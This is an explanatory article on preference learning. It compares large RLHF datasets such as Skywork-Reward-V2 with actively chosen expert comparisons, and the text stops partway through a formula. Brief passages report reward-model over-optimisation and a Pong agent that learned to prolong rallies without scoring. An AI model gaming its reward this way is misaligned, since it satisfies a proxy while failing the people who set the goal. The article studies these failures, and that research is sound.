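# Learning preferences from a few expert answers instead of a large dataset

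## What it means to learn preferences from few answers or from many

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want from their judgements. Someone says which of two summaries reads better, or which of two robot movements looks safer, and an algorithm fits a rule that predicts that person's next judgement. The rule can then rank options for the person or serve as the goal for training another system.

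Chatbot developers have collected thousands to millions of judgements, mostly from hired workers, and fitted a large model to all of them. Designers of decision aids and some roboticists instead ask a few dozen questions of one person whose judgement matters, choosing each question based on the answers so far. The unit in both cases is the query, which is one question put to a person or to a program standing in for one. The query budget is the number of queries a project can make.

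### Why people compare instead of score

Most queries in this field are pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and chooses the better one. People differ in how they use marks out of five, so marks may be less informative than they look. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator gave the lowest or highest mark 10% of the time and another did so 81% of the time. Annotators who compared pairs agreed better with the group's consensus ranking (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than annotators who gave marks (0.71 to 0.87).

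Asking people to compare items can produce fewer errors than asking them for scores, even though scores should in principle be more useful because they can be sorted to give every comparison. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people to either type in numbers or compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. When people judged distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted numbers. The gap was much smaller for advertising taglines, at 29% and 31%, where "error" means disagreement between people because no true answer exists.

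Each comparison gives less information than a numerical score would. Shah and colleagues also showed mathematically that comparisons give the better final estimate only when their noise is low enough, and they advise measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing. The advantage of comparisons seems to extend to language-model judges, which are language models that a developer prompts to compare or grade outputs, with no special training for the task. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a scale built from five such judges' comparisons matched human emotion ratings better than direct scoring did, by 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points.

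To turn comparisons back into scores, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a hidden score r and makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or a 73% chance that a person chooses A. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Fitting uses the formula in reverse to estimate the difference from people's choices. If people chose A over B 73 times in 100, the best estimate of the difference is about 1, but a single answer leaves it very uncertain.

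The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap between the options is large, but they err more often than that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however far apart the options are.

### The standard route: comparisons, reward model, policy

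Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to use many comparisons to change how a model behaves. The best-known early example for language models is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI built with a team of 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This produced a model with some ability to follow instructions, which was the starting point for three more steps.

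1. Collect comparisons. The model produced several answers to a prompt and contractors ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs. The dataset covered 33,000 prompts.
2. Fit a reward model. A reward model is a trained model that gives an output a score meant to predict how much people would like it. For each pair, training reduces the quantity −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is large when the reward model puts the wrong answer on top.
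3. Train the policy. The policy is the model whose behaviour is changing, as distinct from the model that scores it. It answered 31,000 further prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of high-scoring ones.

The third step needs a penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write the usual objective as the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer. Without the penalty, the policy drifts towards outputs unlike any that people compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Raising such a score until real quality falls is called over-optimisation.

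With the whole procedure, labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Developers can collect all comparisons before training, or keep collecting them as the policy changes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the first approach offline RLHF and the second online RLHF. The choice can greatly affect what an agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons before training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

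Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that best satisfies the objective is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π₀ the starting model, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is very expensive to compute. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

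r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. The loss then depends only on the policy, and ordinary training on the comparisons adjusts the policy directly. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected answer half as likely. The implied scores differ by 0.1 × (log 20 − log 0.5), or about 0.37, so the policy in effect predicts a 59% chance that a person would choose the preferred answer.

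In tests on language models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as reinforcement learning or better. It saves computation and engineering effort, but people still have to supply the comparisons.

### The interactive loop

The other approach is to optimise the questions. In active learning, earlier answers determine the next question, whereas in passive learning the questions are fixed in advance or drawn at random.

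Someone is choosing a flat, and the only unknown is how much extra monthly rent a short commute is worth to them. The algorithm starts with eight equally likely values, from £50 to £400 in steps of £50. Asking whether they would pay £75 more for a short commute will probably rule out only one value, because the other seven all predict a yes. If the question is about £225 instead, four values predict a yes and four predict a no, so either answer rules out half of them. Two more questions that each halve the remaining values leave only one.

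People make mistakes, so practical systems adjust the probability of each possibility instead of ruling any out. If the person answers correctly 90% of the time, the first answer raises the probability of each of the four values that agree with it from 12.5% to 22.5% and lowers that of each of the others to 2.5%. If that answer was a mistake, later answers can still raise the probability of the values it lowered.

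Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give the general rule for picking the question. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits, and choose the question x with the largest

gain(x) = H(answer | data so far) − average of H(answer | one particular hypothesis)

The first term is high when the algorithm cannot predict the answer. The second is high when even someone who knew the person's preferences exactly could not predict it, as with two nearly identical flats. A good question therefore scores high on the first and low on the second. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, summarizes the goal as a question that the model is uncertain about and the person can answer clearly. An algorithm that used only the first term could waste questions on pairs about which the person has no settled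 view. The rule evaluates only the next question, because planning the whole sequence is generally intractable.

The loop stops when the budget runs out or when no remaining question is expected to provide enough information. It can also stop once the same option is best under every plausible hypothesis about the person's preferences, which often takes fewer answers than describing those preferences fully. For example, if only two flats are available and the one with the shorter commute costs £275 more, asking whether the person would pay the extra £275 is enough to choose between them, even though the exact amount they would pay remains unknown.

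*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to represent uncertainty in large models, whose hypotheses cannot be listed one by one. The first is a probability distribution over the model's parameters. The second is an ensemble of separately trained models, where a question is worth asking if their predictions differ.

The two routes have partly separate histories. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare items by their positions on a hidden scale, with Gaussian error, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952. In decision analysis, which took shape in the 1960s, an analyst questions one decision-maker about trade-offs and calculates a recommendation from the answers. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to two groups that independently proposed reinforcement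 learning from preferences in 2011. Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to deep neural networks in 2017, researchers applied it to language models from 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

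### Three contrasts inside one phrase

"A few targeted expert answers" means that there are few answers, that someone chose the questions, and that an expert answered them. If an experiment compares a surgeon's answers to 50 selected questions with the public's answers to 50,000 random ones, all three conditions change, and nobody can tell which of them caused any difference in the results.

Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of quantity separately by training simulated robots on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a simulated rater, a program that stood in for a human and based its answers on the task's true reward. With 700 answers, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

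To test question selection, they compared random questions with questions on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. Choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They call their selection rule a crude approximation, so this is weak evidence against better rules, but it shows that a chosen question is not automatically better than a random one. According to Stanford's slides, strategic choice can save 80% of the cost of labelling, which is best read as what is possible under good conditions.

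The third contrast is who gave the answers. Most of the human answers on the standard robot and game tasks came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had read one or two sentences about the task. On the robot tasks, their answers were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as the simulated rater's, except on one task, where they did better. For new behaviours such as a backflip, the researchers gave the answers themselves, so those results don't show how well contractors would have done.

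"Expert" is also ambiguous. A radiologist is an expert because she knows more about scans than other people. A user choosing the tone of his own emails has no special knowledge, but only his opinion counts. Adding more raters might correct a radiologist's mistake, but it would only mix other people's preferences with the user's. InstructGPT had neither kind of expert. Ouyang and colleagues say their model learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

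### What the accuracy figures measure

Studies of preference learning report success in three main ways, and the percentages look deceptively alike.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons on which the learned model picks the option the person picked. Random guessing gives 50%. The ceiling is usually below 100% because people are inconsistent. For example, if two answers differ by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, even a model that knows the true scores will match the person only 73% of the time.

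The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, applies when people have sorted items into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. It is the chance that a randomly drawn acceptable item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn unacceptable one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 here too.

Win rate measures the quality of a trained policy. It is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's output to a baseline's. A win rate of 50% means the policy is as good as the baseline, which may itself be very good.

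Comparing even two pairwise accuracy figures can be misleading, because accuracy depends heavily on which pairs the test contains. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction*, the same five-judge scale agreed with human ratings of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) on 78% of all pairs with different ratings, but on only 68% of pairs one rating point apart. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports that a model's comparisons were 55.1% accurate for answers one quality level apart and 64.4% accurate for answers three levels apart. Agreement between human raters also depends on the pairs. Raters in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) agreed with one another 95% of the time, partly because many of the pairs were far apart in quality.

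An AUC of 0.80 is not equivalent to a pairwise accuracy of 80%, because the AUC averages over every acceptable–unacceptable pair, including the obvious ones, while a preference dataset may consist mainly of close calls. Win rates depend on the baseline model. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt. Converting any of these measures into another requires further facts about the pairs, the baseline and the judge.

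### How much one answer can say

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and it carries the full bit only when both answers were equally likely beforehand. In the flat example, the question about £225 yields one bit and the question about £75 only 0.54. An answer on a finer scale can carry more. Lambert mentions early language-model work that used an eight-point scale of preference strength. Each answer could carry up to three bits, but the researchers reduced it to a binary signal for training.

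Twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million possibilities. Ten items have 3.6 million possible orderings, so 20 comparisons cannot always recover their ranking. If the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.53 bits per answer, or fewer than 11 bits in total. Choosing questions well can bring each answer closer to its limit but cannot raise that limit.

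A learner that does well after 20 answers must get most of its information from other sources. Some may come from assumptions, for instance that the person's preferences are a weighted sum of two or three known criteria, which leaves only the weights to find. Some may come from earlier data. If thousands of other people have answered similar questions, the new answers need only show which of them this person resembles. A pretrained model can also supply information. Even the standard approach with a large dataset relies on one, because developers usually build the reward model from a language model that can already process text, then use the comparisons to teach it which differences between texts people care about.

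Human answers can supply only a small part of what a system learns. In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 human answers, given in less than an hour. At one bit each, those answers would fit into 113 bytes. The answers defined the goal, and the robot learned how to move by practicing in the simulator. When a system appears to learn from very little, it is useful to ask what it already had before the first question.

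## A reward model trained on 26 million comparisons

Skywork AI released Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight reward models, in July 2025. They have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which is small for language models, and the team trained them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The models' strength comes from the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe collecting 40 million comparisons and keeping 26 million for training.

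### Where the comparisons came from

The team took the 26 million comparisons from existing preference datasets, which it downloaded from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In over 99% of the comparisons, a language model wrote the prompt, the answers or both. About 40% of the prompts ask for information and 33% concern code. More than 95% of the comparisons are in English.

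Many of the labels in these datasets were poor. When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the popular public datasets at once, it averaged 68.9% across seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4% for a model trained on the best single dataset.

People therefore checked only a small part of the collection. Fewer than 20 annotators worked over roughly nine months, spending between 10 seconds and five minutes on each pair. Liu and colleagues report that people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. At their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, the total would be nearer 100,000, or about 0.4% of the final training set.

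The annotators could use search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final judgement themselves. In one experiment, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The starting reward model averaged 71.0%. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised that average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had model-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they had the notes, search and chatbots.

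### How a small verified set steered the rest

Language models used the human-verified pairs as a guide to label many more pairs. In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on the model-labelled pairs and tested it on the verified ones. For each verified pair, an algorithm then fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetched eight if the reward model had picked the wrong answer, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if the reward model had picked the right answer with probability p. A confident correct prediction (p = 0.9) therefore brought in one new pair, and a less confident one (p = 0.6) brought in four.

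A panel of language models labelled the new pairs. The prompt for each pair included up to eight similar pairs with their human labels as examples. This is a form of active learning, although models gave most of the answers. These rounds covered about a million pairs.

The remaining tens of millions of pairs went through an automatic filter. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model only on human-verified pairs. The filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the language-model panel or the best reward model from earlier rounds. It discarded 14 million pairs. In a sample of the pairs it kept, people agreed with the label 86% of the time.

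Liu and colleagues also ran the eight rounds without human guidance, with a reward model and language models doing all the filtering. The average score rose from 71.0% to 74.2%. With human guidance it reached 79.0%, so a few human answers improved the result even in a project that otherwise relied on a large amount of data.

### What it cost

Each human-checked pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70, so 100,000 pairs would cost $10,000 to $70,000, not counting the unpaid time of the researchers who helped. Model labels are much cheaper. In a budgeting example, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from the guided panel and $0.01 for a pair that goes through the automatic filter. They estimate that $50,000 would buy more than a million curated pairs, enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to match the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

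Computing costs are harder to pin down. The team trained on 64 Nvidia H800 processors but did not publish the running time.

### Scores on three benchmarks

RewardBench, the first widely used test of reward models, no longer separates the best ones well. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes its scores as close to saturation. Three harder tests are more informative.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user questions that earlier benchmarks had not used. It divides them into six groups: factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five groups, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. Scoring 84% this way is harder than scoring 84% on single pairs. If errors on the three bad answers were independent,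 it would take about 94% accuracy on each pair.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small errors of substance regardless of style. Its answer pairs cover chat, maths, code and safety, and in the hard pairs the wrong answer is better presented. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one on difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on both benchmarks.

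The table includes a more recent competing method, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language-model judge that selects rubrics, reference answers or code checkers to suit each question and collects evidence before deciding. The panel in the table consists of the language models that labelled Skywork's data, acting together as one judge.

| System | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
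|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, best earlier open model | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, 26 million pairs | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, 40 million pairs | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| Panel of language-model judges | 83.2 | 89.0 | 87.8 |
| Skill-RM, 27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

Malik and colleagues tested the 26-million version themselves and also got 84.1, the top score in their comparison. Skill-RM beats the 26-million version on two of the three tests but scores lower than the 40-million version on all three. A system described in a later section, which turns 70 labelled comparisons into written criteria, also matches Skywork on some tests.

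The extra pairs in the 40-million version come from the 14 million that the filter had discarded, with the winner and loser swapped. Because these pairs carry no new labels, the larger version is not a clean test of more data. People agreed with the swapped label in 92% of a sample, so many of the public labels had been the wrong way round. Accuracy rose from 86.5% to 93.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, but by only 0.6 points on the easy pairs. The original labels may often have rewarded style over substance, but Liu and colleagues did not investigate the discarded pairs closely enough to say.

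The project started from 80,000 pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model trained on only these scored 42.4% on the hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. It was built on a different language model, so the extra data may not explain the whole gap between it and the model trained on 26 million comparisons.

### What abundance buys

One benefit of a large dataset is that it can cover subjects as different as coding, medical advice and poetry, which a few dozen questions could not do on their own. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets and found that one helped more with safety and staying on topic, while the other helped more with factual accuracy. Combining them gave a higher average score than either alone for every base model they tried.

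Large datasets also average out random mistakes. If 11 people judge the same pair and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. A reward model similarly averages across pairs that resemble one another, even if each pair has only one label. But averaging cannot remove an error that most raters share, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models on 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as labels. Early in training, accuracy was 82% when the longer answer had won and only 57% when the shorter one had. As training continued, accuracy rose slowly on pairs the shorter answer had won and held steady on the rest. A large dataset can thus correct a model's reliance on a shortcut such as length, if it contains enough examples in which the shortcut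 fails.

The third benefit is a scorer that takes little compute. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts and sampled up to 16 answers to each. At the maximum, one pass through the prompts requires about 3 million scores. A person taking 10 seconds per answer would need nearly 9,000 hours. The panel of language-model judges would be faster than a person, but it runs several large models, often more than once, for each decision. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model runs once per score, and its average across seven benchmarks (85.8% with 26 million pairs) is almost the same as the panel's (86.0%).

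### What it does not buy

A single score cannot represent people who want different things. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and their method probably makes the problem worse. Annotators followed written guidelines rather than their own preferences, prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs they could not decide on. In early experiments that mixed pairs with opposite preferences, reward models tended to rely on irrelevant features such as formatting. Both 8-billion-parameter Llama versions had their lowest score of the seven benchmarks on the one made from real users' votes, at 77.3% and 79.8%. No single model could reach 100% on that benchmark, because users disagree with one another.

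The dataset contains little specialist judgement either. Some pairs were too difficult for annotators without training in the subject, and for these the team used language models with search tools instead of paying experts. These models can check facts, but they are less likely to capture how an experienced surgeon weighs two acceptable treatments.

Changing the target is also slow. If a company decides that its assistant should be more cautious, the old preference is spread across millions of labels, and the verified examples and the gold model reflect it too. Starting again could take months of annotation. Keeping the large model and training it further on a small new dataset requires much less. Wang and colleagues tried this with about 7,000 carefully labelled comparisons. On a test of polished but wrong answers, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.9% after training on the small dataset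 alone and 86.6% when it was first trained on the StackExchange votes. Training on 800,000 comparisons without those votes gave 83.4%.

In predicting real users' votes, training on the same small dataset scored 63.3% alone and 64.9% with the StackExchange training, while the 800,000 comparisons scored 66.2%. The StackExchange data seems to have helped much more with recognising errors than with predicting users' taste.

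### Diminishing returns

In 2024 Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF gained less from extra data and computing power than pretraining did. Most of the policy's improvement came early, and further prompts added little even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Bigger policies also benefited less. With the same reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

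The reward model itself kept improving on maths problems with more data, and new problems helped more than extra solutions to old ones. The plateau was therefore in training the policy, and it does not show that more comparisons are useless.

Later work has shown that the benefit of adding comparisons depends on which ones are added. In an early version of Skywork's project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the model trained on the starting set, whereas adding curated pairs kept raising the score. But most of the gain came early. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million available at that stage, was enough to outperform the best earlier open model.

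The benefit of more data also depends on the kind of judgement. Wang and colleagues found that more forum data steadily improved the detection of deceptive answers at every model size. On questions with correct answers, the benefit was consistent only for their largest model, which has 72 billion parameters. On subjective preferences, they found no improvement at any size. They suspect that the forum voters and the test raters preferred different things, for example short answers rather than long ones.

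Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a formula for how slowly the returns diminish. They find that the improvement in a policy's true quality is roughly proportional to

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. The reasoning is fairly simple. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the learner knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best answer among those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 answers lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of a million about 4.9. A thousand times as many answers improves the best one by only half.

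By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 25%. Going on to 26 million would add another 16%, although that is far beyond the largest experiment, which used 300,000. The formula fitted the experimental results closely, but a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, so the formula has not been tested on labels from real people, who disagree with one another. It also implies that letting the policy move further is worthwhile only if there are enough comparisons to support the move, and that over-optimisation becomes a risk beyond that point.

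The proof assumes that the pairs are fixed without knowledge of which answers are better. It therefore applies only to passive learning and doesn't limit how much choosing questions well could help. For example, collecting labels while the policy trains has cut the number needed about tenfold, as a later section describes.

A better reward model does not always produce a better policy. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found similar results for all the reasonably good ones, which scored between 49.8% and 68.5% on RewardBench 2. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. But Liu and colleagues raised a Llama policy's average on four chat tests from 34.4 to 40.9 by replacing an older reward model, which scored 75.3% on RewardBench 2, with the one they trained on 26 million comparisons. A shared base model may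 explain part of that gain, but a Qwen policy trained with the same Llama-based reward model also improved, from 49.0 to 52.3.

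## An expert whose preferences are a weighted sum of known criteria

A few answers go furthest when the options differ on a handful of known criteria and only the importance of each criterion is unknown. Decision analysts often work this way, and so do market researchers, who estimate how much a customer cares about price, battery life and so on. The model gives each option a score

U(option) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

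where x₁ to xₘ are the option's marks on m criteria and the weights w₁ to wₘ are positive and add up to 1. Skywork's reward model had to learn from millions of comparisons what makes an answer good. Here the analyst supplies that knowledge as a list of criteria, and the expert's answers only have to settle m − 1 numbers, because the last weight follows from the others.

### Halving one unknown weight

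A hospital is choosing a scanner, and its head radiologist cares about image quality and scanning speed, each marked out of 100. Quality has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w. Suppose scanner A is a points better on quality and scanner B is b points better on speed. She prefers A if wa is greater than (1 − w)b, which is the same as

w > b / (a + b)

The analyst can choose a and b to test whether w is above any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert's true weight is 0.7. If A leads by 10 points on quality and B leads by 10 on speed, the question tests whether w is above 0.5, and she picks A. If B's lead grows to 30, the question tests 0.75, and she picks B. Leads of 15 for A and 25 for B test 0.625, and she picks A. These three answers place w between 0.625 and 0.75. Seven answers would narrow it to an interval of width 1/128.

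Random questions are much slower. If w and the tested values are all equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected width after n answers is 2/(n + 2), so reaching 1/128 takes 254 questions. Most of these questions test values outside the interval that is still open, so earlier answers already settle them. Halving the width again takes only one more chosen question, but about twice as many random ones. The expert and the model are the same in both cases, so the gap between 7 and 254 comes entirely from the choice of questions.

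### What errors do to the count

Pure halving cannot recover from a wrong answer. Suppose the radiologist's true weight is 0.7, but she slips on the first question and the search continues below 0.5. She then picks A every time, and after seven questions the interval runs from 0.492 to 0.5. The mistake goes undetected because every later question tests a value inside the remaining interval, and either answer is consistent with part of it.

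An algorithm that allows for errors needs more answers, and how many more depends on the kind of error. The mildest assumption is that the expert gives the wrong answer with the same probability on every question. At a 10% error rate, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, as calculated in the first section, so seven halvings, or seven bits, take at least 14 answers. At 25%, each answer carries at most 0.19 bits and the minimum rises to 38. The gain from choosing questions is still exponential, because each doubling of the precision takes about two more answers at a 10% error rate and about five more at 25%.

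The Bradley–Terry model is less forgiving, because it makes errors more common as the options get closer. If t is the value that a question tests, the chance that she picks A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(w − t)))

The slope s describes how consistent she is. With s = 10, she answers correctly 73% of the time when t is 0.1 away from her true weight and 95% of the time when it is 0.3 away. The most informative question is the one with t equal to w, but there her answer is a coin toss. What the analyst learns from is how quickly the odds change around that point. Statisticians measure this as Fisher information, which is at most s²/4 per answer. The standard error of an unbiased estimate after n answers is therefore at least

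2 / (s√n)

With s = 10, the analyst needs 25 answers to reach a standard error of 0.04 and 400 to reach 0.01. Halving the error now takes four times as many answers, however well the analyst chooses the questions.

Choosing the questions still helps, but only by a constant factor. For a weight near the middle of the range, random questions give about s of Fisher information per answer on average, compared with a maximum of s²/4. Choosing questions can therefore reduce the number of answers needed by a factor of at most about s/4. With s = 10, the expert would have to answer about 63 random questions instead of 25 chosen ones. With s = 40, the factor would be 10, so choosing questions matters most when the expert is very consistent.

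The analyst can also partly control the slope, s, which under the same formula is proportional to a + b, the total size of the trade-off. If both leads grow from 10 points to 20, the question still tests 0.5, but the slope doubles and the same precision needs only a quarter as many answers. Larger differences between the options are therefore better, as long as such options exist and the expert can judge them as reliably as the formula assumes. A later section covers how inconsistent experts are in practice.

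### More criteria

The same method works with any number of criteria. To test whether one weight is above c, the analyst makes option A better on that criterion by an amount proportional to 1 − c and worse on every other criterion by an amount proportional to c. With four criteria and c = 0.25, A could be 30 points better on quality and 10 points worse on each of the other three.

The algorithm can then halve the range of each weight in turn. Seven halvings per weight take 7 error-free answers for two criteria, 21 for four and 49 for eight. The count grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, so this approach suits a handful of criteria but not the thousands of features inside a language model. Comparing two scanners on eight criteria at once is also harder than comparing them on two, so the expert's error rate may rise as criteria are added.

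### Predicting choices and recovering weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, separate two goals: predicting which option the expert truly prefers in new pairs from the same source as the training pairs, and recovering the weights. A model with the wrong weights can still predict well if the errors don't change which option scores higher in those pairs. For example, if all the scanners on the market are equally fast, any positive weight on quality predicts the expert's choices correctly.

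The table summarizes their main results, where ε is the error that the analyst will tolerate.

| Goal | Passive learning, no errors | Passive learning, with errors | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict choices | About m/ε answers | Can take exponentially many; efficient if the pairs are well spread | Efficient |
| Recover weights | Impossible for some sources of pairs | Efficient if the noise model is known and the pairs vary in every direction | About m log(√m/ε) answers without errors; more with them |

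Both negative results concern the worst possible source of questions. For prediction with errors, the proof uses a source that keeps repeating one nearly tied pair. The expert picks the better option only slightly more than half the time, by a margin that can be as small as e^(−1/ε). If ε is 0.1, that margin is 0.000045, and distinguishing her choices from coin tosses would take hundreds of millions of answers. Nobody would collect data this way, and picking the wrong option would do almost no harm because the two are nearly tied. Ge and colleagues show that prediction becomes efficient again when the pairs are spread out smoothly, under both the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's Gaussian version.

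The proof for recovering weights without errors uses a source of pairs in which one option always wins on every criterion. Anyone with positive weights prefers the scanner that is both sharper and faster, so the answer gives no information about w. This shows that some sources of pairs are useless, but not that random questions fail in general, since 254 of them were enough to find the radiologist's weight.

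An expert's mistakes can help here, because their frequency depends on the expert's weights. Suppose the criteria are scored from 0 to 1, and one scanner beats another by 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on speed. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with no extra scaling, someone who gives quality a weight of 0.9 picks the better scanner 68% of the time, while someone who gives it a weight of 0.1 does so 56% of the time. But estimating weights this way takes many answers, and it works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed formula.

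The results for active learning need a correction. When answers contain errors, the algorithm repeats each question many times and takes the majority answer. For Bradley–Terry noise, Ge and colleagues state that the number of answers grows like √m/ε and that this is much better than passive learning. That rate doesn't follow from their own theorem, in which the count is proportional to 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the logistic function evaluated at ε/√(m − 1). For small ε, p₀ exceeds one half by about ε/(4√(m − 1)), which makes the count proportional to

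16(m − 1) / ε²

With four criteria and ε = 0.1, this is 4,800, before counting the number of distinct questions. The count is still polynomial, but it grows with 1/ε², as it does for passive learning from varied pairs. This agrees with the limit of 2/(s√n) above. Under Bradley–Terry noise, choosing questions therefore protects against a bad supply of pairs and reduces the count by a constant factor, but no longer has an exponential advantage.

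The figure of 4,800 is high partly because the criteria are scaled between 0 and 1 and the slope is fixed, so the expert answers even the clearest possible pair correctly only 73% of the time. The algorithm would need far fewer answers from a more consistent expert. It must also be able to invent any pair of options it needs, but a scanner with exactly the right quality and speed may not exist.

### Slicing away impossible weights

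With several criteria, the weights that agree with all the answers so far form a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. Each new answer slices part of it off. The standard polyhedral method, from 2004, slices through the centre each time, roughly across the longest direction. It works well in practice, but successive slices can be nearly parallel, and nobody had proved how quickly the polyhedron shrinks.

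Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, offer a version with a guarantee. Their algorithm finds the smallest ball that contains the polyhedron and plans m − 1 slices through the ball's centre, all at right angles to one another. It then works backwards from each slice to a pair of options that would produce it. Each round of m − 1 answers multiplies the radius of the ball by at most

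√(1 − 1/(m − 1))

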